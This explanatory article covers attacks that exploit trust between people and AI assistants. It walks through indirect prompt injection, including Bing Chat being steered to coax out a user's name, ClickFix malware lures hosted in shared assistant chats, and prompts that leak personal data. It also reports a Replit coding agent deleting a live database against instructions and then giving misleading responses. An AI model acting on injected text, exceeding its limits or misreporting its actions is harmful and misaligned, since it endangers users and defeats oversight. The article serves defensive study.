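# Attacks that target a person and their AI assistant as a single system

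## What does it mean to attack a person and an assistant as one system?

Some attacks on people who use AI assistants depend on the trust between the person and the software. The person relies on the assistant to read, check and summarise, while the assistant's designers rely on the person to stop anything that looks wrong. An attacker who finds a check that each side leaves to the other can do harm without breaking into a computer. Computer scientists have analysed people as parts of security systems since the 2000s, and in 2023 they began to study how an outsider could make an assistant act against its user.

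In a hypothetical example of such an attack, the secretary of a small school asks an assistant with access to the school's email and bank account to pay the deposit on a coach trip. A thief has taken over the coach company's mailbox and used it to send the school a new account number, claiming that the school already confirmed the change by telephone. The assistant finds the booking, matches the amount and the date, prepares the payment, and asks the secretary to approve a deposit to the coach company, with the note "account details confirmed". She checks the name, the sum and the date against her own diary. All three match, so she approves the payment, and the money goes to the thief.

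Both the assistant and the secretary acted sensibly. The assistant reported what the correspondence contained and held the payment until a person had looked at it. The secretary read the request before agreeing to it. But she took "confirmed" to mean that the assistant had checked the number against an independent record, while the assistant's designers were relying on her to catch payments to the wrong account. Nobody rang the coach company to check. Tested separately, the assistant might show no fault, since it obeyed no stranger's command, and the secretary would appear careful.

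An assistant is an AI system that answers a person's requests, whether or not it can also act. Examples include ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude. An agent is an assistant that can act through tools, for instance by sending email, running commands or making payments. *Agentic AIs OODA Loop Problem* (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which agents are "models using tools in a loop". The loop matters for security because at each turn the agent takes in something new, such as a web page, and uses it to help choose its next step. Whoever controls that page therefore has some influence over the agent in the middle of the task.

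Prompt injection is text that makes an assistant follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The injection is indirect when the text is in a page, file or email that the assistant reads. Designers who worry about what an agent might do often make it wait for a person to allow or refuse certain actions. The message asking for that decision is an approval prompt, and a design that includes this step has a human in the loop. In the coach case, the assistant and the secretary were not the independent safeguards they appeared to be, because the secretary relied on a description that the assistant had written, and the assistant had based that description on an email from the thief.

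### Three routes through the pair

An attacker can exploit people's trust in an assistant. People who would distrust a stranger's advice may follow the same advice when a well-known assistant seems to have given it. The attacker deceives the person, who then takes the harmful step, typically by running a command or typing a password. The victim's own assistant may play no part. Kaspersky's *Malware disguised as AI agents* mentions a campaign in which criminals bought Google ads and kept their malicious instructions in a chat on OpenAI's real website. A reader can easily suppose that OpenAI, or its assistant, endorses the advice, but the page only displays a conversation that somebody chose to publish, and readers have to judge its contents themselves.

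Attacks can also work in the opposite direction, with the person passing the attacker's instructions to the assistant. Someone copies a passage from a web page, uploads a document or tries a prompt that a stranger recommended. The person has misjudged what the text is, and the assistant then treats the attacker's words as its user's wishes. In these attacks the assistant, rather than the person, usually takes the harmful step, and it has access to the person's files and accounts. The person relies on the assistant to spot anything hostile in the text, but the assistant is designed on the assumption that users have read what they send and want it done.

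The coach payment is an example of a third kind of attack, the relayed falsehood, in which the assistant passes a false statement to the person. If the statement comes as an answer, the person may act on it by following a link or buying something. If it comes as a request for approval, the agent acts once the person says yes. In both cases, the person believes the assistant has verified what it reports, while the assistant's designers rely on the person to check it. When a compromised agent misleads the person, researchers call the attack agent-mediated deception, and one team tested how many of 303 people noticed it during simulated work tasks. The coach case shows that an agent that hasn't been compromised can also mislead the person if it reads a false statement.

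Real attacks may combine these routes. A person might paste in a stranger's text that causes the assistant to give a false security warning, then run a harmful command to deal with the warning. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, treats the trust between people and agents as exploitable in both directions. The place where a defence could have worked changes from step to step, so it helps to ask at each step what the person and the assistant each believe, and whose word they are relying on.

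### Neighbouring problems

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal deceives a person by posing as someone else, such as a bank or an employer, and it doesn't require an AI assistant. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude to steal passwords or money or to install malware, without compromising the services themselves. These campaigns are borderline cases for this subject, because a fake login page with an assistant's logo is in practice ordinary phishing, and checking the address still helps. An attack is different when a person runs a command because an assistant appears to have recommended it, since the victim then relies on a belief about what assistants know and check. Checking the address also doesn't help in a campaign like the one Kaspersky describes, where the address is genuine.

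Some prompt injections, however, don't depend on human judgement. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider. The user had to be using Copilot but didn't have to click on the email, believe it or approve anything, so a more suspicious user would have been no safer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, classes EchoLeak as a demonstration because no one documented harm to a customer.

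An assistant may also mislead its user when there is no attacker. Kumar and colleagues count 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which had real consequences for somebody. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, adds that the agent then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. Like the school secretary, a person reading those responses has a false account of what the software has done or is about to do. A display of the true action, from a source the agent cannot influence, would help them both, whereas finding and shutting out an intruder would help only the secretary.

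The registry also sorts its records by who took the consequential step. The agent acted in 380 records, and real harm followed in 124 of them. A person acted on an AI system's output in another 36, and real harm followed in 31. These counts do not show that attacks through people are rarer and more damaging. Researchers publish many demonstrations in which an agent acts and nobody is harmed, which lowers the share of agent records with real harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that the registry cannot provide a failure rate, because it has no figures for how often people use assistants safely. The records also vary in scale, and one of the 36 represents more than 30,000 downloads.

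Sorting events this way also treats the person and the agent separately. When a person approves an action and an agent executes it, both contribute, but the registry allows only one causal role per record. A separate field shows whether the action passed through an explicit confirmation step. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 25 involved such a step, and 23 of those came from vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations. The other two came from the field, and two cases are far too few to show how approval prompts fail in ordinary use.

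### Where the idea comes from

Security engineers had trouble accounting for people in their designs long before AI assistants existed. A network protocol specifies which messages computers exchange and in what order. It includes people, if at all, only as assumptions, such as that the user will compare two numbers or keep a password secret. Carl Ellison proposed including them explicitly in a "ceremony". According to his abstract, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), a ceremony adds human nodes to a protocol's computer nodes, along with links such as screens, conversations and data-bearing objects that people hand over. Ellison argued that the ceremony includes everything the protocol leaves out, so engineers can design and analyse those parts with much the same methods they use for protocols.

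*Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis*, a thesis on such ceremonies, explains why the assumptions are worth writing down. Once a protocol is in use, people often behave differently than its designers assumed. The system can then fail to provide the security the protocol was designed to provide, even though every computer in it follows the rules.

The fault in the coach payment is easy to see when the
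 payment is written out as a ceremony. The secretary receives one message before she decides, the approval prompt, which the agent composes from the thief's email. So everything she learns about the account number comes from the thief. Her diary is a separate source, but it holds only the company's name, the sum and the date, which the thief had no reason to change. A telephone call could have provided an independent check on the account number, but the design doesn't include one. On this view, neither the secretary nor the agent is to blame, and a possible repair is to add a second channel that the author of the email cannot write to.

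About six months after Ellison's abstract appeared on the blog, the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor addressed the human node in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008). She observed that many secure systems depend on people for critical tasks and that people often fail at them. She advised designers to keep people out of the loop wherever they can and, where no feasible or affordable alternative exists, to build the system to give the person the best chance of success. Her framework is a systematic way to look for the causes of failure. In the lecture slides *Usable security and the human in the loop*, Mazurek traces the framework to a model from the science of warnings, which follows a message from its source to the person and then to what the person does.

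Cranor considered people who mean no harm but may fail to follow a warning because they did not notice it, did not understand it, or could not do what it asked. People can fail at approval prompts for the same reasons. Agents make another problem more prominent, because the component that asks for a decision may also write the explanation the person relies on to make it. A secretary who pays full attention to a clear, well-designed prompt can still approve a theft if the prompt is false. Better warnings help with inattention and confusion, but they do much less against a message whose content an attacker has shaped.

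Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed how an attacker could do that shaping from a distance. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get round a model's rules. They pointed out that an assistant which searches the web or reads email takes in text from strangers, and that its model does not keep data and instructions apart. An attacker could therefore give instructions to another person's assistant by placing text where it would find it. They called this indirect prompt injection and tried it on Bing Chat (then running on OpenAI's GPT-4), the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and small applications of their own with mock search, email and memory. Bing Chat's filters missed instructions in retrieved text that they caught when a user typed them. In most cases the assistant kept following these instructions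 for the rest of the conversation.

Several of the demonstrations targeted the user as much as the assistant. In one, a researcher played a journalist who had asked Bing Chat about the weather. The injected text told the assistant to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but not how to do it. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, then about work, then whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. Once it had the real name, it used it to urge the journalist to click a link. Greshake and colleagues also had Bing Chat give false summaries of search results. They warned that users might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email, and that the risk is greater when an answer is hard to verify, as with a long document or a source in a foreign language.

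The same paper describes "user-driven injections", in which people paste or type the attacker's text themselves, so it covers two of the three routes. It also describes attacks on email assistants that involve no person, which fall outside the three routes. The paper shows that the attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023. It cannot show how many real users would have given Bing Chat their names, because the researchers played the victims.

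### How far OWASP's category reaches

On 9 December 2025 OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for agentic applications, which it describes as the work of more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The ninth entry, ASI09, is titled "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation"; ASI is the Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarizes the risk: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". Slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, also list emotional manipulation and fake explanations as methods of attack. In the slides' example, which resembles the coach payment, a poisoned entry in an assistant's memory distorts its check of the policy requirements. The assistant reports that a payment to a supplier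 is safe because it has verified those requirements, and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment.

Relayed falsehoods fit this category well, especially when they come as requests for approval. Misleading answers also fit, though less obviously, because the slides cover summaries and recommendations as well as approvals. *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, an account of the entry by the training company SecureFlag, includes the example of a developer who pastes a harmful command into a terminal because a coding assistant suggested it.

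The fit is poor when the person gives the assistant the attacker's text, because the person trusts a stranger's passage and the assistant's output may never mislead anyone. OWASP's list covers the result under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", where attackers redirect an agent through its natural-language input. The same heading covers EchoLeak, which needed no one's help, although advice to users could prevent only the attack that a person delivers.

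Borrowed credibility falls mostly outside OWASP's category. A counterfeit download page with Claude's logo involves no agent output for anyone to over-trust. A malicious chat on OpenAI's website is harder to classify. The text may well come from a real assistant, but the assistant produced it for the attacker, and the victim only reads it afterwards. The category therefore covers one of the three routes, and includes the other two only when an assistant's output then deceives its own user.

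People who apply ASI09 also disagree about whose trust it concerns. Kumar and colleagues assign it when a person relies too much on "deceptive or incorrect agent output" and takes the consequential action, so their definition includes honest mistakes with no attacker involved. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to one widely discussed agent, places the threat with the user, but it also counts an agent that never asks for confirmation, even though nobody has deceived the user. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) instead applies the category when the agent trusts unverified outside input too much or bypasses the confirmation step. Two organisations that report the same number of ASI09 incidents may therefore be counting different kinds of failure.

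The category may be most useful to investigators as a warning about incomplete records. SecureFlag and *OWASP ASI09*, a glossary entry from the security vendor PointGuard AI, both observe that the agent's influence can be hidden because the person performs the final, audited action. The bank's log of the coach payment would show that the secretary approved it. Unless someone had also kept the email, the agent's summary and the exact prompt she saw, the theft would look like her mistake.

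## How do attackers get people to run commands they think an assistant gave them?

Attackers who exploit people's trust in an assistant often want the victim to paste a command and run it on their own computer. This kind of lure, usually called ClickFix, presents the harmful command as a fix, a check or an installation step. It first appeared in 2024, according to Cyber Security News. It typically uses a fake CAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to prove they are human. By late 2025 attackers were also placing such instructions on the ChatGPT and Grok websites, and they later did the same on Claude's. Visitors could mistake these instructions for an assistant's advice.

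### Why the computer lets the command run

A command is a line of text that makes a computer do something. Mac users enter commands in the Terminal application, and Windows users enter them in PowerShell or the Run box. A single line can download a program and start it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that ClickFix pages often copy the command to the visitor's clipboard, so victims may not have to select the text themselves.

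Computers check downloaded applications much more strictly than typed commands. When someone downloads an application with a web browser, macOS attaches a quarantine mark to the file. Before the application first opens, Gatekeeper checks for a recognised developer's signature and for evidence that Apple has scanned it for malware. If either is missing, the user sees a warning and has to override it. Microsoft notes that a command run in Terminal can avoid parts of this process. The browser has only displayed text, and a program the command fetches doesn't normally receive the quarantine mark.

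Apple can't close the gap just by applying the same checks to Terminal, since programmers and administrators use it every day to download and run software that has never been through an installer. To the computer, a victim's command looks the same as theirs. As with the coach payment, the log records the victim's own action but not what the victim believed.

### From a search about disk space to a stolen password

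On 5 December 2025 Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, investigated an alert about Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the victim had searched Google for a way to clear disk space on a Mac, opened a conversation on ChatGPT's website, and run the command in it. The analysts looked for a phishing email or a fake installer and found neither.

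Two results near the top of the search page were shared chats, which are conversations that users have published on the assistant's own website. One was on ChatGPT's site and the other on Grok's. Attackers had created both and manipulated the search rankings to push them up. Huntress got similar results from several other wordings of the question, so the attackers had targeted a whole topic. Google ranks pages by estimating how well they fit a query, without anyone there necessarily reading them, but people tend to assume that a search engine has vetted its top results.

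The page was on OpenAI's site, so its address began with a correctly spelled chatgpt.com and the browser gave no warning. A victim who checked the address would only have felt safer, although it couldn't show who had published the chat.

The page also looked like an ordinary ChatGPT answer, with numbered steps and code boxes, because the attacker had published a real conversation with ChatGPT. Readers could see the answer but couldn't tell how the attacker had steered ChatGPT towards it.

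The advice was plausible because people do use Terminal for maintenance, and the text assured readers that the command wouldn't affect their personal data. The victim couldn't check this by reading the command, because the attacker had encoded the web address in it as a string of seemingly meaningless characters. Only someone who knew that clearing a disk doesn't require a hidden address would have recognized the string as a sign of trouble. The attacker also benefited from a common habit. Huntress points out that people routinely copy commands from Stack Overflow, Apple's support forums and their own chats with assistants, usually without harm.

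The command fetched a script that asked for the system password. Mac users expect to type their password when they change something important, so the request fitted the task, but the prompt had none of the branding of a real macOS dialog. The script silently checked the password and used it to take full control of the machine. AMOS then collected browser passwords, wallet files and the contents of the Keychain, where macOS stores credentials. It also looked for two cryptocurrency applications and replaced them with counterfeits that asked for the owner's recovery phrase. If anything stopped the malware, it restarted within a second.

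The victim never saw a security warning, and a person used to such warnings may take their absence as a sign of safety. Huntress argues that such users aren't careless, and that the attack is "indistinguishable from the help it impersonates". That second claim goes too far, because the encoded string and the unbranded password prompt are both signs of an attack, and ChatGPT labels shared chats as copies of someone else's conversation. But interpreting these signs takes some knowledge, which a person who has to look up how to free disk space may well not have.

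Huntress reserved the name ClickFix for fake verification prompts and didn't apply it to this case, though its later overview of such attacks calls the instructions "ClickFix-like". The distinction matters little for defence, because in both versions the victim pastes the command and the usual checks on downloads don't apply.

### How the method changed in 2026

Other attackers targeted people who wanted to install an AI product. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat*, from the same month, describes a paid Google result for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The link led to a shared chat on ChatGPT's website that posed as an installation guide. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide and then removed the earlier part of the dialogue, so visitors saw the guide without the prompts that produced it. The command in the guide installed AMOS and a backdoor that let the attackers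 control the computer remotely.

By the spring of 2026 the targets included software developers, who are used to installing tools by pasting commands. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one operation from 8 April to 14 June. It began with imitation download pages for Claude, ChatGPT Codex, Perplexity and other tools. The attackers hosted these pages at 92 addresses on GitLab Pages, a free service for publishing websites. On 6 May they began sending people who clicked their Google ads to shared chats on claude.ai instead, and by late May they used only the chats. The chats contained instructions for Mac users to run a command that installed MacSync, another password stealer. About two thirds of the traffic came from the Asia-Pacific region, and 30.5% came from Taiwan alone. After Trend Micro reported the chats, Anthropic disabled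 them, banned the accounts behind them and began adding further protections to its sharing feature.

Some of these chats appeared to come from Apple's support staff. Cyber Security News reports that in a campaign from 12 to 19 June, the attackers set the display name on their Claude account to "Apple Support". The sharing feature attached that name to the conversation. Visitors saw the names of two companies they trusted, and the attackers needed no access to either company's systems.

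Attackers also found methods that don't need a conversation. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a page that the browser-security company Push found on chatgpt.com in May. The attackers had used ChatGPT's feature for displaying web code to imitate an official notice that the service was overloaded. A button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another website, which supplied a malicious program. Victims didn't have to paste a command in this version, so the ordinary checks on downloaded files could still apply. ChatGPT's own controls for showing and remixing the code remained at the top of the page, which could give the disguise away. In June, Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team warned of the same trick in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026). By 1 September, attackers had combined the false outage with ClickFix and were using it against Windows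 users, according to ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026).

Claude has a comparable feature, the artifact, a small page or program that a user makes in a chat and can publish. In July attackers published one that looked like the download page for Claude's desktop application, and people reached it through Bing. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* counts more than 29 affected organisations. Anthropic's standard notice that the content was "user-generated and unverified" appeared above the fake page. Anthropic had removed the artifact by 22 July, but in August Huntress was still seeing infections from the outside website the artifact had sent people to.

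In September attackers turned to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions. Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, describes one called "Plus 5.6", a name that could pass for an official model. People who searched Google for ChatGPT found it among the sponsored results. When they tried to use it, it replied that service was limited and linked to a supposed backup site. This was a Google Sites page with a fake CAPTCHA that told visitors to paste a command. The command installed a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer, including its camera and microphone. OpenAI had taken the custom GPT down by 25 September, and the attackers made another. When Zorz (2026), in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT*, checked the replacement four days later,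 it was still online but no longer led to the harmful page.

### What the assistant contributed

The assistant wrote the harmful advice in some of these cases, but in others the attackers needed only its website or its name.

| Campaign | What the visitor opened | Source of the text | What is known about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-space advice, December 2025 (Huntress) | Shared chats on ChatGPT and Grok | The assistants, steered by attackers | One infection described in detail |
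| Atlas guide, December 2025 (Kaspersky) | Shared chat on ChatGPT | ChatGPT, steered by attackers | No count |
| Developer tools, April to June 2026 (Trend Micro) | GitLab pages, then shared chats on Claude | Attackers for the GitLab pages; unclear for the chats | About 2,530 traffic hits, a quarter of them on claude.ai |
| False outage, May 2026 (Maharaj) | Page displayed by ChatGPT's code feature | Attackers' own page design | No count |
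| Claude desktop download, July 2026 (Huntress) | Published Claude artifact | Attackers' own page design | More than 29 organisations |
| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 (Zorz) | Custom GPT | ChatGPT, following the attackers' instructions | Two incidents confirmed through a custom GPT |

The custom GPT is the only one of these cases in which an assistant answered the victim directly, and it was following instructions that the attackers had openly given it as its builders. An attacker can also use hidden text to make a person's own assistant recommend a harmful step, which is a different attack with different defences.

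The source of the text affects who could have prevented the harm. When ChatGPT writes an installation guide that fetches software from an unknown website, OpenAI could in principle train the model to refuse, or have it flag the conversation when someone tries to publish it. Training the model doesn't help when an attacker designed the page and ChatGPT only displays it, so the rules for publishing matter more in that case. If criminals use only the brand, the AI company may have no part in the attack, and prevention depends on search engines, advertising companies and hosts such as GitHub.

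Attacks can be very large even when they use only an AI product's name, without an assistant's website or answers. Microsoft describes a campaign that advertised an invented AI plug-in to visitors of free film sites and targeted more than 66,000 devices in one run on 13 March 2026. In April a criminal set up a fake GitHub page for DeepSeek V4 within hours of the model's preview, and four days later Bing ranked the page above the official one for at least one search.

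The figures in the table count different things, so they can't be added or ranked. Trend Micro reports over 2,000 victims, but its data are traffic hits, and many of those visitors may have closed the page. Securonix reports that the Claude artifact had 7,100 page views before Anthropic removed it, but page views are weak evidence of how many people ran the download.

Palmer reports at least 40 infections from the custom GPT campaign. But Zorz quotes Huntress as saying that it responded to at least 40 incidents that came from the Google Sites address, and confirmed that two of them had gone through a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the fake CAPTCHA another way, or left no record of how they got there. The figure of 40 therefore covers the wider campaign, and the number of people deceived by a custom GPT could be two or more.

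### How common ClickFix is

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 ranked ClickFix attacks of all kinds as the most common way for attackers to first get into a victim's systems, with 47% of the attacks it counted, according to SC Media. Microsoft counted attacks that its own services observed, so they may not represent crime in general. The next year's edition, Microsoft (2026), still lists ClickFix among the techniques that exploit people's behaviour.

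Only some ClickFix attacks involve an assistant, and Microsoft's ranking doesn't measure how many. Figures from the security company Sophos give a rough idea of how often AI is involved in ordinary casework. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its response team tagged 86 cases for AI involvement, and a review confirmed 34 of them as adversarial uses of AI. Those 34 include cases in which criminals wrote malware with AI tools, so even fewer involved a victim who trusted an assistant. But some of these cases probably go uncounted, because investigators often start from an infected machine and may never learn which web page the victim had been reading.

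According to Maharaj, Push found that people reach ClickFix pages through search rather than email in four out of five cases. This helps explain why assistants' websites attract these criminals. Search results don't pass through a company's email filters, and a person who searches for help has chosen the topic and expects instructions. A page on a well-known AI company's site fits that expectation, and security software seldom blocks the address.

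### Stopping the advertisement

Most of the 2026 campaigns began with a paid search result, so the ad is the earliest point at which anyone could stop them. Trend Micro asks Google to verify ads more strictly when they lead to shared conversations on AI platforms. A general ban on such ads would probably do little harm to honest businesses, since few of them need to advertise a chat that somebody else published. The ban could exempt AI companies that advertise pages they wrote themselves.

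Removing bad ads one at a time is much less effective, because attackers run so many campaigns. Trend Micro saw 33 new Google campaign numbers in the last wave of the Claude operation, and Cyber Security News reports 22 in the week of the false Apple Support chats. Reviewers may also have trouble seeing what victims see. Maharaj found the ChatGPT ads hard to reproduce and suspects that the attackers showed them only in certain places and at certain times. Microsoft describes more than 250 websites that checked each visitor's browser and showed the harmful instructions mainly to real Mac users, while automated scanners got a harmless page. Attackers can't hide the instructions in a shared chat as easily, because the AI company controls how the page loads. An advertising company that opened the chat would probably see the same text as the victim, which makes these ads easier to screen than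 most.

Screening advertisements would not have helped the person with the full disk, because those chats appeared in ordinary, unpaid search results. Microsoft likewise found no sign of paid advertising behind the false DeepSeek page. Huntress advises individuals to install ad blockers, but these don't block unpaid results either.

### Limits on what a shared page can display

The labels that ChatGPT and Claude put on published content could interrupt the attack when the page opens, but they are easy to miss and hard to interpret. Kaspersky thinks a careful user would understand at once from ChatGPT's notice that the page is only an anonymous visitor's conversation. That may be true of people who know that chats can be shared, but someone who doesn't could take "a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous" as confirmation that ChatGPT had written the advice. The labels don't protect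 everyone, since some visitors were still infected, but nobody has reported how many left after reading one.

AI companies could restrict the pages themselves. The simplest restriction would stop account holders from publishing under a well-known company's name, which would inconvenience almost nobody. Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and that people reach through paid ads. That combination is stronger evidence of an attack than a command alone, because programmers often share chats full of commands for good reasons. Removing every command from shared chats would make them much less useful to programmers. A milder rule could leave the command readable but disable the copy button for visitors, though they would have to do some retyping.

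Companies could also move users' pages to a separate domain, so that a stranger's page no longer appears under the main brand. The GitLab part of the campaign suggests this would help only somewhat, because GitLab Pages already has its own domain, gitlab.io, and people still clicked through to the fake download pages there.

So far, the main response has been to remove chats and artifacts after someone reports them. Huntress says these campaigns may stay up for only hours or days, but the people behind "Plus 5.6" soon had a replacement. Removing a chat or artifact also leaves the attacker's other websites working, as the infections in August showed.

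### Warnings when someone pastes a command

MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) reported on 25 March that Apple's Terminal could now block a paste and warn users about possible malware. The warning says that scammers often persuade people to paste text into Terminal, and it lists "chat agents" among the places where such instructions appear.

The security researcher Patrick Wardle (2026) took the feature apart and explains in *No Paste for You!* that macOS notifies Apple's malware-protection software before the pasted text reaches Terminal. The notification includes the text and identifies the source and destination applications. The software can then allow or refuse the paste. Despite its alarming wording, the first version of the warning didn't scan the command for malicious content, according to *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a technical note on the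 feature.

Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* now distinguishes two kinds of alert. A general warning appears when a person who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes something from a website, a chat agent, or a messaging or email app. The person can dismiss it by choosing "Paste Anyway". A stricter alert appears when macOS recognises known malware in the command or script, and Apple describes no "Paste Anyway" button for it. Known malware is easier to deal with, but attackers can change their files and addresses quickly.

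The general warning would have interrupted the disk-space attack at a useful moment, after the victim had decided to trust the advice but before the command could do anything. It rarely interrupts ordinary users, because they seldom open Terminal. To avoid disrupting programmers, Apple doesn't show it to people who use Terminal regularly. But those are the people the attackers targeted with fake pages for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in a campaign that began two weeks after the warning's release and continued into June. Nobody has published how many of the victims had the new version of macOS or saw an alert, so the campaign doesn't prove that the warning failed.

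Whether the attack succeeds still depends on whether the person clicks "Paste Anyway." A guide the reader already trusts can mention the warning and explain it away. According to Cult of Mac, Apple didn't explain the alerts until months after they first appeared, so people who wondered whether theirs was a mistake had no official explanation to check in the meantime. Experiments can test how well people respond to warnings about assistants.

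Other security companies would like to build on Apple's mechanism, but Apple reserves it for its own software. In February, Wardle had added a similar protection to his free security tool, BlockBlock, that detects the keyboard shortcut for pasting. He considers this less reliable than a check inside the operating system. Apple's warning also doesn't protect Windows users, whom several of the later campaigns targeted.

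### Limits on scripts at work

Employers can intervene at the last step, when the command runs. Zorz suggests disabling the Windows Run box for ordinary staff and restricting PowerShell. Huntress recommends restricting scripts that come from the clipboard and allowing only approved applications to run. Accountants and receptionists would hardly notice these limits, but they would constantly interrupt programmers and system administrators. Employers therefore tend to grant exceptions to programmers and administrators, whose accounts also have the most valuable access.

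A list of approved applications can also miss an attack. In the September campaign, the attackers loaded their trojan through a genuine program that Canon had signed. An employer who approves software by its publisher's signature would have let that program start, and might have caught the attack only if the rules also covered the extra files it loaded.

Employers that can't block commands can monitor for suspicious ones, a protection that people at home don't have. Microsoft advises employers to look for Terminal activity that begins shortly after web browsing and then downloads or decodes something. This doesn't inconvenience staff, but it means monitoring their computers more closely and having people review the alerts. A password stealer may also have sent off the stolen data before anyone reads the alert, so the employer still has to change every password and end every session stored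 on the machine.

### What a person can check

The usual advice to individuals, as Zorz puts it, is that no legitimate website, CAPTCHA or fix will ever ask a visitor to paste something into a command window. This is right about CAPTCHAs, and remembering it would protect people from the fake check in the September campaign. But it isn't quite true of software, because AI tools have made installation by command normal, as Maharaj observes, including for many people who can't tell a good command from a bad one. A beginner who learns that the rule has exceptions may treat each new case as another exception.

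A more workable rule is to limit where commands come from. Yarochkin, a researcher at Trend Micro, recommends that people install developer tools with official package managers, which are programs that fetch software by name from a maintained catalogue. They then don't have to judge a stranger's instructions. Package managers still require some typing and don't help with questions like how to free disk space, but they let people install software without going through the search result and the shared page.

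Kaspersky also suggests that people who can't tell what a command does paste the suspicious text into a chat with an assistant and ask what it does and whether it is safe. When Kaspersky tried this with the false Atlas guide, ChatGPT warned against following the instructions, even though ChatGPT had written them for the attackers. The answer may have differed because a new conversation contains none of the attackers' earlier prompting. The method only helps people who are already suspicious. It is also safest with an assistant that can reply but not take actions, because a stranger's text may contain instructions meant for the assistant.

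## How do people end up carrying an attacker's instructions into their own assistant?

AI companies train assistants to do what the user asks but to ignore instructions in the web pages and emails they read. So an attacker gains a lot by persuading the user to submit the attacker's instructions. The user might do this by copying a prompt, clicking a link or button, or installing an add-on.

### Why the user's message carries authority

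OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they appear. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Ordinary text in the user's message has the user's authority, but quoted text, images and anything a tool returns have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. ChatGPT should therefore ignore an instruction to search the user's email if it finds it on a web page, but treat the same sentence as a request if the user copies it into the message box.

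The model ranks instructions by channel because it has little other evidence of who wrote them. The application labels each message as the user's before the model receives it. Writing style isn't conclusive, since people often use prompts that a colleague wrote. The content helps if a request is plainly harmful, but many attacks ask for routine things, such as finding an email, opening a page or remembering a preference. Quotation marks can protect someone who wants the assistant to examine a suspicious passage, but they don't help someone who wants the assistant to follow it.

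OpenAI has since revised the document and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it still has a chain of command, in updated form, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar in practice to its predecessor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution for Claude also counts end users among the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh.

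### Prompts copied from a website

Websites such as PromptBase offer ready-made prompts. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a job applicant who finds one there that is supposed to polish her cover letter. The prompt is a jumble of words, symbols and several alphabets, so she can't tell what it does. She submits it with her letter, gets an empty reply, assumes that it failed and tries another. But the assistant has already picked out her name, phone number and email address and sent them to the attacker by loading an invisible image.

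Although the applicant is imaginary, the prompt worked in tests. Fu and colleagues used an automated search on freely downloadable models to find such prompts, then showed that they also worked on commercial assistants built on similar models. On LeChat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, the prompt triggered the leak every time, and about 80% of what it sent was genuine personal information. These figures measure what the assistant did once it had the prompt, not how many people would paste a block of gibberish into a chat. An attacker might do better with a long, readable prompt that contains one harmful line. Mistral has since restricted the images that LeChat can display (Willison, 2024), which closed the channel that carried the data out.

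This attack ends with the conversation, although the attacker keeps the data. A copied prompt can have a longer effect if it also includes an instruction to save something to the assistant's memory.

### Links with the request already filled in

Most major assistants accept links that open a new chat with text already in the message box. These links have ordinary uses. For example, Anthropic suggests putting them in monitoring alerts so an engineer can start investigating a fault with one click. The person sees a link to a genuine assistant, but the link's author chose the text that the assistant receives.

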